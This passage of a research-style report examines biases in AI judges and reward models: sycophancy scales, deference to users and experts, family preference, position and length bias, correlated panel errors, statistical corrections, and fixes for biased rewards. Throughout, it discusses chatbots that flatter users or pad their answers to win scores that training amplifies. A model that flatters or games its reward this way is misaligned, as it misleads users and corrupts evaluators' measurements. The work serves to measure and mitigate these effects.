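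Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, studied what people perceive as sycophantic. Across three studies, 877 participants each read a conversation and rated the chatbot. The ratings separated into three related factors. The table shows how each factor correlated with trust in the chatbot and with its perceived empathy in the second and third studies.

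| Factor | Sample item | Trust | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.45 |

People trusted flattering chatbots less, but agreement made almost no difference. Flattery and agreement still tended to occur together (correlations of 0.61 and 0.49), partly because the researchers instructed one set of chatbots to both agree and flatter and another to challenge the user.

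The scale can't measure deference to false claims because none of its eight items covers whether the user was right. A chatbot that confirms a correct belief could score high on uncritical agreement. One that praises the user lavishly before correcting a mistake could score low on uncritical agreement and high on obsequiousness.

Rehani and colleagues also had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations and concluded that automated raters can do what human raters do. The models separated the sycophantic chatbots from the others, but they rated the sycophantic ones 1.9 to 2.2 points higher on excitement, while people rated them 0.4 points higher. The models may have scored a general impression of sycophancy instead of judging each factor separately.

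The weight-removal experiment also suggests that flattery and factual deference are separate. Removing the weights did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback on users' work or excessive validation of their views. This is weak evidence because the feedback scores were noisy; removing random weights moved Llama's score for feedback on arguments by 9 points.

### What a sycophancy score for judges needs

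All of these experiments tested models answering users rather than judging answers, and most used questions with definite answers. The task made a difference in *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), which gave eight models an argument against their own answer, either in the user's next message or side by side with that answer for the model to judge. On average, the models accepted the argument 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% as judges.

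Most of the difference was that models switched more readily in conversation, whether the argument was right or wrong. Averaged over the eight models, moving the argument into the conversation raised acceptance of wrong arguments from 31% to 45% and of right ones from 56% to 66%. With equal numbers of both, the formula above gives an accuracy of about 62% for judging and 61% for conversation. GPT-4o-mini instead accepted more arguments as a judge. The prompt format changed along with the user's role, so the experiment doesn't isolate deference to the user.

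A test that isolates deference to the user would keep the same two answers and change only who holds the opinion and whether that opinion is right. The hypothetical judges below show why the test needs both changes. Each figure is the share of verdicts for the answer that agrees with the opinion.

| Opinion in the prompt | Judge that trusts anyone | Judge that defers to the user | Judge that ignores opinions |
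|---|---|---|---|
| None (share for the wrong answer) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong, held by the user | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong, held by someone else | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| None (share for the right answer) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Right, held by the user | 90% | 90% | 80% |

A test that uses only the first two rows gives the first two judges the same sycophancy score of 20 points. The third row shows that only one of them treats the user differently. The last row shows what a judge loses by ignoring users. With these numbers, deferring to the user improves accuracy if users are right more than two thirds of the time.

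JudgeBiasBench, a March 2026 benchmark of 12 judge biases, has neither condition. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built it from pairs of answers that people had ranked. For the sycophancy item, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the worse answer to be more sycophantic and the better one less so. The score is the share of a judge's initially correct verdicts that become wrong. On 295 pairs, it was 8.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 14.8% for o4-mini and 39.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Seven reward models scored between 10.5% and 20.5%.

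The item's definition covers answers that "agree with or flatter the user", so a single number combines the two behaviours. The rewriting changes only the answers, so if the original prompt contains no opinion, the answer has nothing to agree with and the item mostly measures flattery. The sycophantic answer is also always the worse one, so a judge that penalised all agreement would get a perfect score.

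Some verdicts may have changed in response to rewriting in general, and testing a neutral rewrite would show how many. Across all the biases tested, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right. Its overall bias score was 11.4%, but its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Zhou and colleagues don't give this breakdown for sycophancy alone. They also discarded pairs if Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer preferred the better answer after the rewrite. This removes pairs whose quality ranking really changed, but it also removes pairs on which flattery led Gemini to the wrong verdict, so the benchmark may understate the bias of similar judges.

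Other tests each supply one of the missing conditions. Fein and colleagues included users who were right but no other source, while *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) used another source but not the user. In the paper's printed example, a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, yet it failed the work after a false warning attributed to an expert. Its score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the warning. A test limited to users' opinions would miss this deference to an expert over the judge's own check.

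Both conditions would be easy to add to a benchmark like JudgeBiasBench. If neither answer addresses the user directly, the same pair of answers works for every row of the table, and only the sentence stating the opinion has to change.

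## Acting on a bias estimate that may be wrong

How much a poorly measured bias matters depends on how people use the scores. Suppose a scorer gives longer answers a bonus of 0.1 in log-odds. The longer of two equally good answers then wins 52.5% of the time. This barely changes a ranking, and the bonus cancels out if two chatbots write answers of similar length.

Training on the same scores amplifies the bonus, as in the earlier example of a preference for longer answers. A chatbot that wrote long and short versions equally often before training will write the long one 73% of the time afterward if β, which sets the penalty for changing the chatbot, is 0.1, and 99% if it is 0.02. A bias that an evaluator can reasonably ignore may therefore be a serious problem for a developer who trains on the scores.

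### Biases next to leaderboard gaps

Awuni and colleagues compared their average family lift of 6.7 points with the gaps between adjacent models in an AlpacaEval top ten from May 2026. The median gap was 1.09 points, and the lift exceeded eight of the nine gaps. They stress that this only compares sizes, because support in their panel and a win rate on AlpacaEval are different quantities. The full lift applies only if there is a single judge and it is related to only one of the two models. With one related judge in a panel of four, the lift shrinks to about 1.7 points, still more than the median gap.

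Many of these neighbours aren't reliably ordered in the first place. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points from the choice of prompts alone. Ayyagari found that with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, four to six of every nine neighbouring pairs on a leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because of this sampling error. Adding prompts shrinks the error but doesn't reduce a family preference, so the bias matters more on larger benchmarks.

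Awuni and colleagues also found that a panel with one judge related to a candidate gave a different outcome from a family-balanced panel on 18.5% of pairs. Family preference probably doesn't explain all of these differences, since removing one family from a balanced panel also changed 2.2 to 13.4% of outcomes.

### Safeguards that work in either direction

Judging each pair in both orders cancels an average preference for a slot, whichever slot it is. But if the evaluator records a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order, weak preferences are lost too. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The two verdicts differ, so the pair counts as a tie, although the average probability, 67.5%, still favours that answer. Evaluators who have access to the probabilities should average them instead.

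Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. Evaluators with plenty of prompts could instead judge twice as many pairs once each, in random order. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer on half of the pairs and goes by position on the rest. If chatbot A is better on 60% of pairs, both methods give it an expected win rate of 55%, with nearly the same precision for the same number of calls. But only judging in both orders lets evaluators measure how often the judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped.

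Letting the judge declare ties requires no extra calls, but it relies on the judge reserving ties for close pairs. The judges in Zarei and colleagues' summary study often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Evaluators should decide how to count those cases before they see the results.

Hiding authorship also has no downside, provided nothing else in the prompt reveals the author. Other comments about an answer can distort a judge's verdict as much as the author's name. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) left pairs of code samples unchanged and added one cue at a time to the judge's prompt, such as an appeal to authority or a hint that one sample was a refined version. Several cues raised accuracy when they pointed to the right sample and lowered it when they pointed to the wrong one, sometimes by enough to change how models ranked. A distracting cue reduced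 a GPT-based judge's accuracy on unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Evaluators lose nothing by removing such cues unless the cues contain real evidence, such as a test result.

### Panels with correlated errors

A panel of judges from several families can average out family preference, because each judge favours different answers. It can't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for padded answers. It also reduces ordinary errors only if the judges make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with a formula from survey statistics:

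effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

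The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But evaluators don't know in advance which judge will be best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the sentence pairs, so the expected accuracy of a judge picked at random was 4.5 points lower than the panel's. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which human annotators disagreed. Judges that side with a large human minority on such a sentence all count as making the same error.

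Other panels show similar correlations. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a panel with few effective votes can be useful. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from the same judge in their study of judge upgrades.

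| Votes | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 10 judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 5 votes from one Qwen3 judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| 5 votes from one MiniMax judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |

The formula gives the correlation in the third row and the effective number of votes in the last two rows. An evaluator who treats each vote as independent evidence will report too narrow a margin of error with any panel. Treating each pair of answers as one observation avoids this.

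### Running the judge again

Repeated runs measure how noisy a judge is but barely improve its accuracy. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of Yang and colleagues' adversarial pairs with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Repeating the evaluation matters more for some judges than others. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same top one, three and five models in all ten runs, even though its individual verdicts changed. The noisier Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and results from more than one judge.

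Using a second judge probably adds more than rerunning the first. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings of two models, based mostly on vendors' product tiers and public leaderboards. Twelve held in every run of Gemini, but only eight held for every judge. Because the expected orderings may be wrong, these results show how much a ranking depends on the judge, but not which judge is right.

### Correcting scores with human labels

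A small set of human labels can correct a judge's average score without anyone knowing what causes its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the chatbot's corrected accuracy and p is the share of its answers that the judge accepts. q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Both q₁ and q₀ are calculated from the human labels.

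Suppose people label 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The judge accepts 90 of the correct ones and rejects 70 of the incorrect ones, then accepts 600 of 1,000 new answers. The corrected accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 50%, ten points below the judge's figure. Its uncertainty comes from the n new answers and from the m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct answers that people labelled:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

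= (0.000240 + 0.000525 + 0.000225) / 0.36 = 0.00275

The corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 40 to 60%. Lee and colleagues add small-sample adjustments that hardly change this interval. The uncorrected score has a narrower interval, 57 to 63%, but that interval excludes the corrected estimate. Even if the judge scored unlimited new answers, the corrected interval would only narrow to about ±9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

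In this example, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and have people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the chatbot itself, which would give a margin of ±6.9 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. Even in the most favourable case, a judge that recognises correct and incorrect answers equally well must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

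Another method, PPI++, combines the two sources:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the labelled ones)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. With 200 randomly chosen labels and 1,000 other answers, the margin in the example falls to ±5.7 points. However, the labelled answers must be representative of those under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that this type of estimate becomes biased if the labelled set contains a different share of correct answers than the set under evaluation. Their formula avoids that problem, so evaluators could in principle reuse one labelled set for many chatbots.

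Reusing the labels is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for every chatbot, and a judge that favors its own model family does not. Suppose chatbot A is right 50% of the time, and the judge has the error rates above. Chatbot B, from the judge's model family, is right only 45% of the time, but the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers instead of 30%. The judge then accepts 62.5% of B's answers, and the correction based on A's labels gives B an estimated accuracy of 54%, so B appears four points better than A when it is actually five points worse.

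Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on real biology questions. Judge quality can be summarized as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when judging answers by Gemma 3 12B. Checking for such differences requires separate human labels for each chatbot, which removes much of the saving from using an LLM judge. Fiedler adds that finding no significant difference between chatbots isn't enough to show that the judge's error rates are the same for each.

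### Norman and colleagues' protocol

Norman and colleagues propose five checks before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report agreement with people after correcting for chance.
2. Judge pairs in both orders and report how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
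5. If repeat reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 10 points before calling the judge reliable.

The fourth check is especially useful. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench.

The first check is sound, but the researchers overstate what it shows. They report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a chance-corrected kappa of about 0.48, and they put chance agreement at about a third. Those numbers would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, so most of the drop from 85% to 0.48 probably comes from ties, not from chance agreement.

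The second check should include the flip rate, since opposite order effects can cancel out in the average. The fifth check's 10-point limit is loose when neighbours on a leaderboard are about a point apart. None of the five checks covers self-preference or family preference.

Norman and colleagues also advise evaluators to stop emphasizing length bias when they use standard pairwise prompts. They base this on the near-zero correlations discussed earlier, which may come from a coding error. Zhou and colleagues found much larger effects when they shortened the better answer in a pair and lengthened the worse one. These edits turned 11.2% of correct verdicts into wrong ones for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 30.5% for o4-mini and 73.8% for Auto-J-13B, an older model built for judging.

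The test is deliberately adversarial and, like the benchmark's sycophancy item, has no neutral rewrite as a control, so its percentages don't predict errors on ordinary answers. But it tests whether a chatbot could gain by padding its answers, which matters for a public leaderboard and even more for training. The advice to give length less attention is premature, and a padding test on a few hundred pairs takes little work.

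### Four ways to handle a biased reward

Leaving the reward alone takes the least work and makes sense when the estimated bias is close to zero. But training could amplify a bias that the estimate missed.

A penalty is easy to add, but the developer has to know the direction and size of the bias. The penalty can also shift the problem to another feature. For example, Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a chatbot more confident and less accurate.

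Editing the training pairs changes the reward model itself. For each preference pair, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra rejected answers that contained a subtle mistake and displayed a feature such as length, citations or flattery. GPT-4o then checked that the chosen answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% that failed. They trained the reward model to score the chosen answer above all the rejected ones at once:

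loss = −log [ e^(r(chosen)/τ) / (e^(r(chosen)/τ) + sum of e^(r(rejected)/τ) over all rejected answers) ]

Here r is the reward and τ is a constant set to 0.5. With one rejected answer and τ = 1, this is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. The table shows results for a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The first three rows are averages over nine biases.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With edited answers |
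|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts that became wrong when the feature was added | 31.2% | 9.3% |
| Accuracy on original pairs | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy on edited pairs | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | 60.6% | 56.6% |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The two models also used different loss functions, but the edited answers account for most of the improvement. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, adding the edited answers without changing the loss reduced the first measure from 33.3% to 14.4%.

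The third row suggests that the training overcorrected. The edited pairs were harder than the originals before training, because the worse answer had the attractive feature, but easier afterward. Every extra answer in the training data combined such a feature with a mistake, so the reward model may have learned to treat length or citations as signs of a bad answer. The rewriting may also have made some mistakes easier to spot. Distinguishing these explanations would require pairs in which the better answer is the long or well-cited one.

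More edited data isn't necessarily better. For a prompted judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, raising the ratio of edited to original pairs from 1:4 to 4:4 left the first measure almost unchanged (10.8% and 11.9%) but lowered accuracy on another benchmark, RMB, from 60.7% to 53.2%. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with their corrected reward models, so their results don't show how the correction holds up under optimisation.

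Monitoring means checking the chatbot's answers at intervals during training. If answers get longer while human ratings or accuracy on checkable questions stay flat, the developer can stop and adjust the reward. Monitoring detects side effects that a fixed test set would miss. The developer doesn't need a correct estimate of the bias beforehand, but does need a measure of quality that is independent of the reward model. Monitoring covers only the features the developer thought to track. It can be combined with any of the other three options.

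### Choosing a length penalty

Suppose a developer has to choose a length penalty λ before knowing the reward model's true length bias b. For simplicity, assume that training changes the average response length by b − λ standard deviations, that the original length was right, and that the loss is the square of the change.

| True bias | No penalty (λ = 0) | Half penalty (λ = 0.5) | Full penalty (λ = 1) |
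|---|---|---|---|
| Favours length (b = +1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| None (b = 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Disfavours length (b = −1) | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Expected loss if the chances are 60%, 30% and 10% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The developer is fairly confident that the reward model favours length, yet the full penalty is no better than none. A 10% chance that the bias has the opposite sign accounts for more than half of the full penalty's expected loss. The general formula is:

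expected loss = (average bias − λ)² + variance of the bias

The best penalty equals the average of the plausible biases, here 0.5. If all three cases were equally likely, the average would be zero and the developer should apply no penalty. That is realistic, because the newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' maths test scored verbose solutions lower.

If answers that are too short do twice as much harm as answers that are too long, the best penalty in the original example falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. This might apply to a medical chatbot, where a short answer could leave out a warning. The example also ignores side effects on other features, which could be another reason for a smaller penalty.

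Only a better measurement of the bias, not a different choice of λ, can remove the second term in the formula, which is 0.45 in this case. A test that would reveal the true bias is worth running before training if its total burden on the developer, including the delay, is less than 0.45 on the same scale.

### Correcting early or waiting

Acting on weak evidence is easiest to justify when a safeguard works whichever direction the bias takes. Swapping the order of answers helps whether a judge prefers the first or the second, and removing the author's name helps whether the judge favours itself or its rivals. If these biases turn out to be small, the evaluator has wasted little more than some judge calls. Acting early matters more when the judge is used in training, because users may encounter the resulting chatbot before researchers have measured the bias well.

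Waiting makes more sense for corrections that depend on the direction of the bias, such as length penalties or training data in which every flattering answer is wrong. If the estimated direction is wrong, the correction adds to the bias. An estimate from an older model is weak evidence of the direction.

Evaluators can often avoid choosing between raw and corrected scores by publishing both. If both give the same ranking, the uncertainty about the bias doesn't matter for that comparison. If the rankings differ, readers can see that the result depends on the correction.

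A developer has to train the final chatbot on one reward, but can first run short trials with no penalty and with a moderate penalty. The developer can then compare the resulting chatbots using independent raters or questions with checkable answers. If neither chatbot is clearly better, the developer has little reason to add the penalty, though a longer training run could still amplify a bias that did not show up in the short trials.
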